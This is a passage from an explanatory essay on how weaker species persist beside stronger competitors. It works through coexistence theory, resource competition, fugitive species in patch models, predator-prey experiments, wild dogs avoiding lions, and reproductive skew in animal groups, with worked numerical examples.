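When the coefficients are 0.6, the weaker species adds 31 individuals and reduces the stronger one by 19, so the contest is not constant-sum. The stronger species would still grow in number if the weaker one vanished. As the coefficients rise towards 0.8, where the weaker species can no longer survive, the total population falls towards 100 and the contest becomes more like dividing a fixed pile of grain.

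Small populations can also die out by chance, which these equations leave out. Badali and Zilman (2020) study how random births and deaths can eliminate one species from a mixture that the equations treat as permanent (*Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*). A weaker competitor that only just meets the condition for survival may therefore not survive for long.

If both coefficients are well above 1, the species that arrives first can win. At 1.5, for example, 100 residents of the stronger species take up the equivalent of 150 of the weaker one's places and shut it out. If the weaker species arrives first, its 80 residents take up the equivalent of 120 places, more than the 100 available to the stronger species, and shut it out.

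### Handicap and niche difference

The ecologist Peter Chesson found a more general way of putting this, which ecologists call modern coexistence theory. It separates two things that the equations mix together. One is how far the species' niches overlap, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). The other is the species' relative fitness, which here means overall competitive ability. The weaker species persists if its fitness relative to the stronger is greater than their niche overlap:

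f₂/f₁ > ρ

*Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence* calculates both quantities from competition coefficients. In the notation used above, its formulas become

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) and f₂/f₁ = (K₂/K₁) × √(α₁₂/α₂₁).

The last square root adjusts for any difference in how strongly the species affect each other. In the worked case they affect each other equally, so the square root equals 1 and the weaker species' relative fitness is 80/100 = 0.8. With coefficients of 0.6, the overlap is 0.6, and the weaker species survives because 0.8 is greater than 0.6. With coefficients of 0.9, the overlap is 0.9, which is greater than 0.8, so the weaker species does not survive.

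The full condition also has an upper limit, because the stronger species has to survive too. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, a study of clumping and single-celled yeast, requires relative fitness to lie between ρ and 1/ρ. Both limits come from testing whether each species can grow from very small numbers while the other is already established, a test explained in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*.

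Equivalently, the weaker competitor survives if the niche difference, 1 − ρ, is larger than its handicap, 1 − f₂/f₁. A species with 95 per cent of its competitor's fitness needs a niche difference of just over 5 per cent, which might come from feeding a little lower in the water. A species with a tenth of its competitor's fitness needs a difference of more than 90 per cent. With a thousandth, it needs more than 99.9 per cent, so almost any shared need would eliminate it. The river agent and the forest agent have no overlap, so the weaker one survives however weak it is. Once the stronger one starts to build boats, their needs overlap, and the weaker one's survival depends on how much weaker it is.

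A weaker species can therefore gain from a smaller handicap or a larger niche difference, but equal fitness alone is not enough for both species to persist. Suppose people harvest the stronger species until the two are equally fit. If their niches are identical, neither tends to recover when it becomes rare, so their numbers drift until one dies out by chance. If their niches differ, a species that becomes rare escapes most of the competition from its own kind and tends to grow back.

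Two species can coexist even when they share a nearly fixed total. DeLong and Vasseur (2012), in *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function*, grew *P. aurelia* with *Colpidium striatum*, another single-celled bacteria-eater. The larger species ate larger bacteria and the smaller one smaller bacteria, and the two coexisted. But living together did not increase their combined biomass or oxygen use, and individuals competed as strongly with the other species as with their own. The theory allows this when competitors are almost equally fit, because a niche difference too small to noticeably raise the total can then be enough for them to coexist.

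### Surviving on the least

Competition coefficients summarise the effect of one species on another without describing how that effect arises. The American ecologist David Tilman started from the resource the species compete for. Every species needs a certain level of a resource to replace the individuals it loses, and Tilman called this level R* (pronounced "R-star"). The population grows when the resource is above R* and shrinks when it is below. When several species depend on one limiting resource, the species with the lowest R* wins, because it keeps growing until the resource is too scarce for the others.

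If each individual gains at a rate a × R, where R is the level of the resource, and dies at a rate d, then R* = d/a. Suppose a frugal species has a = 0.1 and d = 0.2, so its R* is 2, and a fast one has a = 0.2 and d = 0.8, so its R* is 4. When the resource stands at 20, the fast species looks stronger because it grows at a rate of 3.2, compared with 1.8 for the frugal one. But as the populations grow, the resource becomes scarcer, and the frugal species can push it down to 2, which is too low for the fast one to sustain itself.

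With two limiting resources, both species can persist if each has the lower R* for one of them. Each must also use relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth, so that it holds itself back more than it holds back its competitor. Even then, the outcome depends on the proportions in which the resources arrive.

Tilman tested this with diatoms, microscopic algae that need silicate for their glassy shells and phosphate for growth. In 76 long-running competition experiments, published in 1977, he grew *Asterionella formosa* with *Cyclotella meneghiniana* at different ratios of the two nutrients. *Asterionella* could live on less phosphate, and it won when phosphate limited both species. *Cyclotella* could live on less silicate, and it won when silicate limited both. At ratios in between, each species ran short of a different nutrient and both persisted. Tilman had measured each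 species' needs separately, so he could predict the results before he grew the two together.

How well the rule has done in other researchers' tests is disputed. Thomas Miller and colleagues reviewed 1,333 papers that cite Tilman's theory and found only 26 with well-designed tests. According to a 2007 critique, *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?*, the review counted eight experimental papers in favour of the R* rule and five against. The critics, who knew some of those five studies well, went through all 13 and concluded that 12 supported the rule. Miller, Burns and colleagues replied in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* by restating their main conclusions, including that few papers test the theory well and that most of the tests took place in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems. The disagreement over four of the 13 papers shows how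 much the count depends on what is judged a successful prediction. The shortage of tests outside the laboratory matters more than this disagreement for anyone who wants to apply the rule elsewhere.

### The upper shore

The best-known field example comes from the rocky coast of Scotland. Macmillan's *Competition can affect species' distributions*, a textbook chapter, describes two barnacle species whose larvae both settle between high and low tide. Adult acorn barnacles live lower down, and the smaller stellate barnacles live mostly higher up, where they are exposed to the air for longer and are more likely to dry out.

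In a study published in 1961, Joseph Connell removed acorn barnacles from some patches of rock and left them on others. On the lower shore, stellate barnacles survived much better in the patches without acorn barnacles. In the other patches, acorn barnacles grew over them, crushed them or prised them off the rock. The lower shore was therefore part of the stellate barnacle's fundamental niche but hardly part of its realized niche.

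A later experiment tested what keeps acorn barnacles off the upper shore. When an opaque roof shaded them, they survived the summer there and overgrew the stellate barnacles. With a transparent roof or no roof, the acorn barnacles died in midsummer and the stellate barnacles persisted. The weaker stellate barnacle therefore has a refuge on the upper shore because heat keeps its competitor out, and it would lose that refuge if the area became cool and damp enough for acorn barnacles.

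Competition is less consistent where the two zones meet. *Revisiting Connell* describes an experiment on the middle of the shore at Plymouth, in which ecologists thinned out acorn barnacles and a close relative of the stellate barnacle at two similar sites. They used digital photographs to track growth and deaths for eight weeks and found conflicting patterns. This suggests that crowding does not have the same effect everywhere on a shore, though eight weeks is a short part of a barnacle's life, so the experiment hardly overturns Connell's result.

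Gause produced a comparable boundary in his tubes. He put nine species of single-celled organisms together at six levels of acidity, which he set by adding different amounts of a phosphate salt. Grown alone for a week, *P. bursaria* did equally well in the medium without the salt and in the most acid one, reaching 86 individuals per half-cubic-centimetre sample in each. In the mixed tubes without the salt, the species *Holosticha* kept *P. bursaria* scarce. The salt harmed *Holosticha*, and wherever Gause had added it, *P. bursaria* took over and began to crowd out another species. By the sixteenth day there were two distinct communities, one with phosphate and one without, and almost no intermediate ones. A weaker species can therefore disappear suddenly when gradually changing conditions cross a threshold.

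### Niches made by competition

In these examples, each species was already better at something. Competition can also create such differences, most simply through behaviour. Gause describes how species with different strengths push each other into the parts of the habitat that each uses best, so competitors that could live anywhere in the tube end up living mostly apart.

Over generations, competition can change the species. Individuals that resemble the competitor have to share their food with it and leave fewer offspring, while those that resemble it least do better. If these differences are heritable, the two species diverge. Ecologists call this character displacement.

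Peter and Rosemary Grant observed competition changing the beak size of the medium ground finch on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. The species eats seeds, and only birds with large beaks can easily open the biggest and hardest ones. When small seeds ran out during a drought in 1977, large-beaked birds survived better and the average beak grew larger. The large ground finch, which is even better at opening hard seeds, settled on the island in 1982. When another severe drought came in 2003 and 2004, it had eaten much of the supply of large seeds. This time the medium ground finches with large beaks died in greater numbers, and the average beak became smaller.

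The earlier drought is a useful comparison because it pushed beak size the other way when the competitor was absent, but the evidence comes from two droughts on one island. The population shifted toward smaller beaks because many of its members starved, and it could shift only because some already had small beaks and there were small seeds to eat. A species with less variation might have died out.

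Competition does not always push species into different niches. *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences*, a study of meadow plants, cites work in which competition limited the evolution of niche differences and one species instead quickly evolved a greater fitness advantage. The weaker species is then worse off, because its fitness disadvantage grows while its niche stays the same.

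### Too many plankton

In 1961 Hutchinson described what he called the paradox of the plankton. Drifting algae live on light and a few dissolved nutrients in water that looks much the same throughout. If each resource can support only one species, a lake should hold only a few species, but even a small volume of water can contain many.

A weaker competitor can survive if conditions change before it is completely excluded. The species that is winning in cold, still water in April may be losing by June. The weaker species has to do better than its competitor at some times and be able to survive the rest, so one that is worse in every season will still lose. Desert annuals survive unfavourable years as seeds. If two species germinate in different years, each grows mostly among its own kind, and its seeds stay in the soil through the years that favour the other.

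Predators can have a similar effect. In one laboratory culture, one species of bacteria always displaced another when the two were alone, but they coexisted when researchers added a single-celled predator that ate both. Counting nutrients is therefore a poor way to count a habitat's niches, because a niche can also be a season or a way to avoid being eaten.

One objection to these answers is that no observation could disprove the principle of exclusion. Because no two species are exactly alike, an ecologist can always attribute coexistence to some difference that nobody has measured yet. If one species disappears, the ecologist can conclude that the niches were too similar. Used this way, the principle fits any outcome, so it can't predict whether two species will coexist.

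The objection is fair against explanations made up afterwards. It is weaker when researchers measure each species separately and then predict what will happen when they meet, as Tilman did with his diatoms. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list similar controlled tests with bacteria, plankton and land plants, but note that ecologists still disagree about whether the ratio of nutrients or the absolute amounts matter more.

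Modern coexistence theory also makes testable predictions, because it compares two measurable quantities, differences in niche and differences in fitness. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* paired strains of baker's yeast with strains of a bacterium, *Lactobacillus plantarum*. The researchers added each species in small numbers to a culture of the other and used the growth rate of the weaker one to measure how strongly the pair coexisted. Differences in fitness accounted for 48 per cent of the variation between pairs, and differences in niche for only 8.5 per cent. Both effects were in the direction the theory predicts. But the researchers also used the newcomers' growth to calculate niche overlap, so the niche result was not an independent test. They measured fitness in cultures of each species alone.

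That result does not show that niches generally matter less than fitness, because fitness will account for most of the variation in any sample where every pair has about the same niche difference, even if no pair could coexist without that difference. The study of alpine meadows found the opposite result, that the direction a slope faces affects how uniform the vegetation is by changing niche differences, not fitness differences.

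Such tests are much harder outside the laboratory. The most direct one is to remove a species from a community, bring it back in small numbers and see whether it increases, but few ecologists can do that with trees or fish. In 2010 Adam Siepielski and Mark McPeek reviewed 323 papers on coexistence and accepted only 10 as evidence of it. Seven had tested whether a rare species could increase, and three had shown in some other way that a species' population grows more slowly as it becomes more common. The test can also mislead, because some species need others of their kind to breed or defend themselves. They may fail to return from small numbers even though a larger population would have lasted.

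One way around the difficulty is to measure plants in small plots and calculate the outcome. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* did this with two small flowering plants, *Plectritis congesta* and *Valerianella locusta*, in wet and dry conditions. The researchers recorded how many seeds germinated and how many seeds each plant produced among different numbers of neighbours. They used a model of population growth to estimate the niche and fitness differences between the species. Where the two compete directly, the native *Plectritis* should drive out the introduced *Valerianella*.

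Yet both plants grow in the same remnants of oak savanna. Exclusion may be slow, or the plots may have lacked some difference in soil or shade that exists in the remnants. Or *Valerianella* may lose wherever the two meet but keep spreading seeds to patches that *Plectritis* has not reached.

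## Surviving by reaching empty ground first

A plant species that loses wherever it meets its competitor can still persist if it reaches empty ground, grows there and sends out seeds before the competitor arrives. Ecologists call this a fugitive species. It may need the same soil, light and water as the species that displaces it.

Richard Levins and David Culver proposed a model of this in 1971, and Alan Hastings and David Tilman later developed it. The model divides a landscape into many equal patches, each with room for one occupant. Occupants die at a rate m, which empties their patches, and while they live they send out colonists that land on patches at random. The stronger species takes any patch where it lands, even if the weaker one already lives there. The weaker species can settle only on empty patches. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patches that the stronger and weaker species hold,

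dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

Each c is a colonisation rate, the number of colonists one occupied patch sends out per year. The last term in the second equation stands for the patches the stronger species takes from the weaker one. The first equation does not contain p₂, so the stronger species spreads as if the weaker one did not exist.

The stronger species stops spreading when it holds 1 − m/c₁ of the patches. If a tenth of all occupants die each year (m = 0.1) and each occupant of the stronger species sends out an average of 0.2 colonists a year (c₁ = 0.2), it stops at half the patches. It cannot fill the rest because half of its colonists land on patches it already holds, and the other half only replace its dead.

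Now imagine a few members of the weaker species arriving in this landscape. Each year they lose a tenth of their patches to death and another tenth to the stronger species (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). Half of their colonists land on patches that the stronger species holds and die there. To replace losses of 0.2 per patch when only half its colonists succeed, the weaker species has to send out more than 0.4. In general, it persists if

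c₂ > c₁²/m

If c₂ is 0.8, for example, the weaker species settles at 25 per cent of the patches, and another 25 per cent stay empty. Without its competitor, the weaker species would hold 87.5 per cent. The contest is therefore not constant-sum, because the stronger species gains 50 percentage points while the weaker one loses 62.5, and the share of patches in use falls from 87.5 to 75 per cent. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, point out that the share in use generally falls when better competitors that colonise more slowly join a fast coloniser.

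The weaker species depends on deaths among the stronger. If m falls to 0.05, the stronger species holds three quarters of the patches and c₂ must exceed 0.8. If m falls to 0.01, the stronger holds 95 per cent and c₂ must exceed 4. If nothing ever died, the stronger species would eventually fill every patch, however fast the weaker one spread. A fugitive can survive for a while on a frontier that opens only once, but to survive indefinitely it needs new ground to keep opening up.

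### When habitat disappears

One might expect the weaker species to suffer most when people destroy part of the habitat. In the patch model, the stronger one can disappear first. Suppose that only a fraction h of the patches remains habitable and that colonists landing on the others die. The stronger species then holds h − m/c₁ of all the original patches, as long as that number is above zero. With the same rates as before (m = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8), the populations settle at these levels:

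| Patches still habitable | Stronger species holds | Weaker species holds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 0% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

The stronger species sends out twice as many colonists as it needs to replace its dead, so it survives only if at least half of them land somewhere habitable. As the habitat shrinks, it takes fewer patches from the weaker species, which spreads until the stronger one has gone. After that, the weaker species can survive with an eighth of the landscape, because it sends out eight times as many colonists as it needs to replace its dead.

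Tilman, May and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, extended this result to many species. Their model predicts that as destruction increases, species die out in order from the best competitor to the poorest. Being common in the surviving fragments does not protect the best competitor. In the two-species model, it dies out once the share of patches destroyed reaches the share it originally held. A dominant species that held a tenth of the landscape would therefore disappear after a tenth of it was destroyed, even if the destruction then stopped.

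Extinction may come long after the damage that causes it. If 55 per cent of the patches in the example become uninhabitable, the stronger species will eventually die out. But once it is rare, it declines by only about 1 per cent a year. At that rate it takes around 70 years to halve, although a single occupant lives for only ten years on average. Tilman and colleagues call such delayed losses an extinction debt. They also predict that the same amount of further destruction causes more extinctions when a habitat is already badly fragmented.

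The prediction depends on colonists landing blindly. Seeds drifting on the wind may fall on a car park, but a bird looking for a nesting site can fly past one. A species that chooses where it settles should therefore withstand more destruction than the table suggests. The order of extinction also depends on the best competitors being the slowest to spread. A review of the idea, *Extinction debt*, reports that its strongest critics object to this assumption because the relation between competitive ability and colonising ability is not simple.

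### One orange ahead of the predator

In *Experimental studies on predation* (1958), the biologist Carl Huffaker tested in the laboratory whether prey can survive by moving faster than its predator. The prey was the six-spotted mite, which lived and fed on oranges, and the predator was the western predatory mite. Unlike a competitor, a predator starves if it eliminates the weaker species. If this dependence were enough to protect the weaker species, the prey should have been safe.

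Macmillan's *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles*, another textbook chapter, describes how Huffaker placed oranges among rubber balls on large trays. He usually added 20 female prey mites, then two female predators 11 days later; both species can reproduce without males. Prey kept without predators levelled off at between 5,500 and 8,000 mites. When predators were present, they multiplied, ate all the prey and then died out. Spreading the oranges further apart delayed the extinctions but did not prevent them.

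Huffaker then gave the prey an advantage in travelling. The predators walk from orange to orange, but the prey can also spin a silk thread and drift on air currents. He laid a maze of Vaseline barriers to slow the predators and set up wooden pegs from which the prey could launch themselves. Predators still wiped out the prey on one orange after another, but some prey had usually left for an orange without predators. The two populations rose and fell three times in eight months.

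According to Macmillan's chapter, a sufficiently complex environment can produce stable cycles. Huffaker was more cautious in his abstract, because after the third cycle the predators ate too many prey and the system collapsed. He did conclude that prey do not need a refuge that completely excludes predators. An orange was safe only until a predator found it, and the prey survived for months by reaching new oranges in time.

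In a later experiment, Huffaker and his colleagues spread the prey's food over three wire shelves in a cabinet. Predator and prey lasted for 490 days, until a disease ended the experiment. When the researchers tripled the food and changed nothing else, the populations did much worse. The extra food supported more prey and therefore more predators, which searched the cabinet so thoroughly that they overexploited their prey during the first crash. More resources can therefore hurt a weaker party if most of the gain goes into increasing the number of its enemies.

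In *Stability Implications of Dispersal Linked Ecological Models*, Jones (1975) notes that Huffaker needed elaborate efforts to keep the prey alive, and that Gause could keep *Paramecium caudatum* alive with a predator only by adding more *Paramecium* now and then. Jones also describes a simulation in which John Maynard Smith let predators and prey move at random among 25 cells. Coexistence was more likely when the prey were highly mobile and had some refuge, when predators could migrate only for a limited period, and when there were many cells. Most of these conditions limit how quickly the predator can catch up, and a small arena with a fast predator meets few of them.

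### Wild dogs and lions

Large animals can also survive by keeping away from a stronger competitor. African wild dogs hunt in packs, often for the same prey as lions, but a lion weighs about seven times as much as a wild dog and can kill one when they meet. For *Spatial Risk Effects From Lions Compound Impacts of Prey Depletion* (2024), Goodheart, Creel and colleagues tracked both species in and around Kafue National Park in Zambia from 2018 to 2022. They put GPS collars on members of 10 wild dog packs and 16 lion prides, and estimated how heavily each species used every square kilometre of the study area.

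Wild dogs spent less time in places that lions used more, even after the researchers accounted for vegetation, water, roads and legal protection. This association was more than twice as strong in the wet season as in the dry season. Over the whole year it was modest, less than a quarter as strong as the association with distance from the main rivers. That estimate understates how much ground wild dogs lost to lions, because it covers only places the dogs used at all. Resident packs completely avoided the Busanga Plains and the area around Hook Bridge, where prey was plentiful and the lions' ranges were small and predictable.

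Accounting for the number of lions in each pride hardly changed the results. Goodheart and colleagues suggest that wild dogs avoid places where they can expect lions, however many there are, because even one or two are dangerous.

Wild dogs that avoid lions also avoid places with more prey. In Kafue, their main prey are puku and impala, two antelopes that are most common near water. Lions also concentrate there, so wild dogs tend to live farther away in the woods, where they can hunt common duiker, a smaller antelope that lions seldom take. Earlier studies found similar trade-offs elsewhere. *Spatial and temporal avoidance of risk within a large carnivore guild* reports that impala made up 71 per cent of the wild dogs' prey in South Africa's Kruger National Park, yet the dogs did not favour the habitats where impala were most common. In Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve, wild dogs hunted disproportionately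 often in places where they met less prey.

Individual wild dogs in the core of Kafue survive about as well as those in parks with more lions and prey, but their packs are much smaller and range over huge areas, apparently because they avoid lions. The researchers infer that avoiding both lions and prey-rich areas probably takes enough energy to affect the whole population. The study did not measure energy use, and scarce prey could account for some of the difference.

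Avoiding lions doesn't make wild dogs safe. In one study, lions killed 13 of the 35 wild dogs whose cause of death was known. None of these killings took place in the areas lions used most, probably because the dogs rarely went there.

Kafue has only about a third as many lions as comparable parks, because poachers have killed so much of the prey. Wild dogs haven't benefited from having fewer lions around, and Goodheart and colleagues think one reason is a change in the lions' diet. Buffalo and other large prey have become scarce, so lions now rely heavily on the animals that wild dogs prefer, which has increased the overlap between the two niches.

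Leaving the park has not been a good alternative. Prey is scarcer outside, and wild dogs there face wire snares and catch rabies from domestic dogs. In 21 cases with known outcomes, wild dogs left their packs to look for a new home. In 12, they founded packs and bred mainly inside the park, while in only two did they succeed mainly outside it. One of those two packs soon died of rabies, and a snare killed the leading male of the other. Land with few lions is therefore a usable frontier for wild dogs only if it also has enough prey and few other dangers.

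Tracking in other parks suggests that wild dogs and lions can share a region while mostly using different parts of it. In Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, *The successful reintroduction of African wild dogs* found that wild dog and lion territories overlapped by 56 per cent, but the core areas where they spent most of their time overlapped by only 17 per cent. Only about a tenth of the lions wore collars, so the true overlap may be greater. In Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, a small fenced park in South Africa, home ranges overlapped by 49 to 82 per cent, yet *Space Use of African Wild Dogs in Relation to Other Large Carnivores* found that wild dogs spent most of their time in areas without lions.

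The pattern is less clear in Tanzania's Ruaha-Rungwa region. *Spatial co-occurrence patterns of sympatric large carnivores in a multi-use African system* reports that wild dogs were detected less often at sites that lions used, but the evidence that lions excluded them from whole home ranges was not statistically significant, perhaps because wild dogs were detected so rarely. Cheetahs coexist with lions differently, since the two species' ranges overlap substantially.

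Wild dogs persist for a different reason from the fugitives in the patch model. They live in poor woodland that lions seldom use, much as the smaller barnacle lives on the upper shore. But heat kills the larger barnacle there, whereas lions can enter the woods, so the wild dogs have a refuge only as long as lions find better hunting elsewhere.

### Whether better competitors spread more slowly

In the patch model, a weaker species can persist only if it colonises faster than the stronger one. The stronger species can survive only if c₁ is greater than m, so c₁²/m, the rate the weaker species must exceed, is always greater than c₁. Ecologists call the assumption that better competitors spread more slowly the competition–colonisation trade-off.

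A plant that puts more of its energy into roots can live on poorer soil but has less energy left for seeds. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) suggests that this may explain the trade-off in the grasslands that Tilman studied.

Fast colonisers and strong competitors can share a habitat. On the shore of southern California, green algae and barnacles quickly cover a boulder that waves have overturned, and red algae replace them if nothing disturbs the boulder again. *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities* shows a similar pattern in bacteria on a chip with a row of 85 tiny chambers joined by corridors. *Escherichia coli* reached new chambers first and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* later took them over, but *E. coli* persisted in the row by moving to other chambers. Both examples clearly show that fugitives exist,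 but not how common they are.

Counting species in the field can't settle the question. Hastings and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any set of abundances with any ranking of competitors, given suitable colonisation rates. Suppose one species holds 10 per cent of the patches and another holds 60 per cent, with m = 0.1. If the rare species is the stronger, colonisation rates of about 0.11 for it and 0.37 for the common one produce those abundances. If the common species is the stronger, rates of 0.25 for it and 0.83 for the rare one produce the same abundances. To test the trade-off, researchers need to find out separately which species wins and how fast each spreads.

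Hastings and colleagues discuss a careful 2016 study of trematodes, which are parasitic flatworms, that established both the competitive ranking and the abundances. The study concluded that the trade-off explained part of the pattern but that other factors also contributed. Hastings and colleagues reply that the trade-off alone could have produced the abundances. But by their own proof, it could have produced any abundances, so the fact that it could have produced these is weak evidence that it did.

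Another difficulty is that the stronger species in the model must be able to evict an established occupant. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* notes that if it can only compete for empty patches, the species can coexist only if their rates of colonisation and death balance exactly. Otherwise one species takes over. In the worked example, the supposedly weaker species would take over, because it can persist with an eighth of the patches empty while its competitor needs half. Eviction seems to happen among sea squirts and in Tilman's grasslands, but it appears to be negligible in many very diverse communities, including tropical forests. Ecologists have long looked for a trade-off among forest trees between making large seeds and making many of them, but even if they find one, the basic patch model does not explain how those trees coexist.

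A species' colonisation rate can also change when competitors are present. Jeganmohan, Tucker and Cadotte (2014), in *Colonization Rates in a Metacommunity Altered by Competition*, studied four microscopic aquatic species and found that two reached new patches sooner when a competitor was present. One was *Colpidium striatum*, already a good disperser, and the other was the slowest of the four. A weaker species that leaves sooner under competition has a better chance of surviving than it would at a fixed rate, but a stronger species may speed up too.

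The trade-off can also fail altogether. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* uses the patch model to examine newcomers that both compete well and spread fast. These newcomers can leave native fugitives with no patches to live in.

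## How the option to leave limits domination in animal groups

Members of one species need nearly the same food, mates and nesting sites, so a weaker animal cannot count on a separate niche to protect it from a stronger one. But it can often leave, and how badly the stronger animal can treat it depends partly on how well it would live elsewhere.

The ecologists Fretwell and Lucas described two ways animals might spread over good and poor habitats. In the ideal free distribution, each animal knows how good every habitat is and settles wherever it would do best. Crowding makes a habitat worse, so newcomers fill the best one until it is no better than the next. As *The economics of early inequality* explains, all occupied sites then offer an equally good living, and the empty ones a worse one. In the ideal despotic distribution, some animals hold the best sites and keep others out. The holders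 may be the strongest or may simply have arrived first.

Suppose ten birds can each live in a rich wood or a poor one. In the rich wood, each bird gets 12 units of food a day minus one unit for every bird living there. In the poor wood, each gets 8 units minus one for every bird there.

| Distribution | Birds in the rich wood | Food for each | Birds in the poor wood | Food for each | Total food |
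|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal free | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 50 |
| Ideal despotic: the four strongest hold the rich wood | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 44 |

The six weaker birds lose 18 units in total and the four stronger ones gain only 12, because the poor wood becomes overcrowded while the rich one could hold more birds. How much the weaker birds get depends on the quality of the poor wood. If it started at 11 units instead of 8, they would get 5 units each, even though the strongest still kept the rich wood to themselves.

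*Despotic aggression in pre-moulting painted buntings* lists several field cases that look despotic. Male dickcissels, a North American songbird, settle more densely in clover fields than in pastures, yet the males in clover also attract more females. If males could settle freely, more should move into the clover until they did no better there than in the pasture. Among black-throated blue warblers, adult males hold the better sites and younger, first-time breeders take poorer ones. Some of the younger males may get a good site later, so a single season's count can exaggerate how much they lose over a lifetime.

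### When guarding pays

A strong animal gains from keeping others out only if the food it saves is worth more than the effort of guarding. Biologists call this economic defendability, an idea that goes back to a 1964 paper by Jerram Brown. Imagine a bird that can eat at most 10 units of food a day. If it doesn't guard its patch, intruders eat half the food there. Guarding takes effort equivalent to 3 units of food.

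On a patch with 4 units, the bird gets 2 if it doesn't guard and 1 if it does. On a patch with 10 units, it gets 5 if it doesn't guard and 7 if it does. On a patch with 40 units, it can eat its fill whatever the intruders take, so guarding wastes energy. With these numbers, the bird gains from guarding only when the patch holds between 6 and 14 units. *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway* describes lower and upper thresholds of this kind.

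The effort of guarding food also depends on how widely the food is scattered and how many competitors want it. When food is thinly scattered, an animal needs a large area to feed itself, which is hard to patrol. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* notes that more competitors can mean more intrusions, and therefore more effort spent guarding. If extra intruders raised that effort from 3 units to 6, the imaginary bird would do better not to guard, however much food there was, and intruders nearly as strong as the owner would raise it further. Guarding unpredictable food also risks wasted effort, because the food may not reappear in the same place. *Pathways to social inequality* applies the same reasoning to early human groups, where livestock and crops made food denser, more predictable and so easier to monopolise.

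A weaker animal may therefore feed beside a stronger one simply because driving it away isn't worth the trouble.

### The price of keeping a subordinate

A bird in the overcrowded poor wood gets 2 units of food. If the owner of a good territory let it in as a helper, the bird would be better off as long as it got more than 2. Many birds, mammals and insects live in such groups, where subordinates help raise the young of dominant animals and sometimes have young of their own. Biologists call the unequal division of breeding within a group reproductive skew.

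Vehrencamp (1983), in *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies*, assumed that dominants can tilt the division in their own favour until subordinates would do better outside the group. Later researchers turned this into the concession model, in which the dominant concedes just enough breeding to make the subordinate stay. For two unrelated animals, the smallest share the subordinate will accept is

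p = x/k

where x is the number of young it could raise alone and k is the number the pair raises together. Suppose the subordinate could raise 0.6 young alone on average, the dominant could raise 1, and together they raise 2. The subordinate will stay for 0.6/2, or 30 per cent. If its prospects alone fall to 0.1, it will stay for 5 per cent.

| Young the subordinate could raise alone | Smallest share it accepts | Young left to the dominant |
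|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 60% | 0.8 |

In the last row, the dominant would do better alone, so the pair splits up. More generally, Nonacs and Hager (2011) show in *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments* that a division can suit both animals only if the pair raises at least as many young as the two would raise separately.

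The subordinate with a 30 per cent share has 0.6 young, the same as it could have had alone, so the whole gain from cooperation goes to the dominant. The dominant can also gain by making life outside the group harder. Cutting the subordinate's prospects there from 0.6 to 0.1 lets the dominant keep another 0.5 young, so it benefits if it loses fewer than 0.5 young in doing so.

Events outside the animals' control can also change these prospects. *Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)* estimates that a subordinate jackal that left could expect 13 per cent of the breeding success of a dominant without helpers in normal times, but 42 per cent during an outbreak of parvovirus, when more territories were vacant. A pair with one helper raised 1.49 times as many pups as a pair without. If the helper were unrelated to the pair, the smallest share of the group's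 pups that would make staying worthwhile would therefore rise from about 9 to 28 per cent during an outbreak. Helpers are usually the pair's grown offspring, however, so they may stay for a smaller share.

Kinship lowers the price because a relative's young carry some of the subordinate's own genes. If r is the relatedness of the two animals and d is the number of young the dominant could raise alone, the smallest acceptable share becomes

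p = [x − r(k − d)] / [k(1 − r)]

For full siblings, r is 0.5. With the original numbers, a subordinate sibling will stay for 10 per cent instead of 30. If it could raise only 0.1 young alone, the result would be negative, so it would stay and help without breeding.

### Threats and struggles

In the example with prospects of 0.6, the dominant could give up as much as half the breeding before it would do better alone. If the subordinate gets between 30 and 50 per cent, then neither animal is worse off than if they parted. In the concession model the dominant controls the division and offers the minimum, while in the restraint model the subordinate decides how much to breed and stops just short of the point at which the dominant would evict it. *Cooperative breeding and the selection for information sharing among groupmates* classes both as transactional models and notes that both assume animals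 might leave.

A subordinate with poor prospects elsewhere may still have leverage if it can fight. Suppose it could raise only 0.1 young alone but has a one in five chance of overthrowing the dominant and taking its place. Fighting is then worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 young, so the dominant has to concede 10 per cent of the breeding instead of 5 to prevent a fight. Biologists call the extra share a peace incentive. Nonacs and Hager point out that this reasoning holds only if each animal's success alone depends on its own qualities and not on a prize such as the nest. If the animals would fight over the nest when they part, the outside option already includes the chance of winning it.

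The dominant can also threaten to evict the subordinate, and can use this threat to reduce the subordinate's share if it would keep a valuable nest or territory afterward. The threat is weaker when the value comes from the partnership itself. For example, a dominant male turkey that displays to females with a subordinate partner could drive the partner off, but it would then attract fewer mates.

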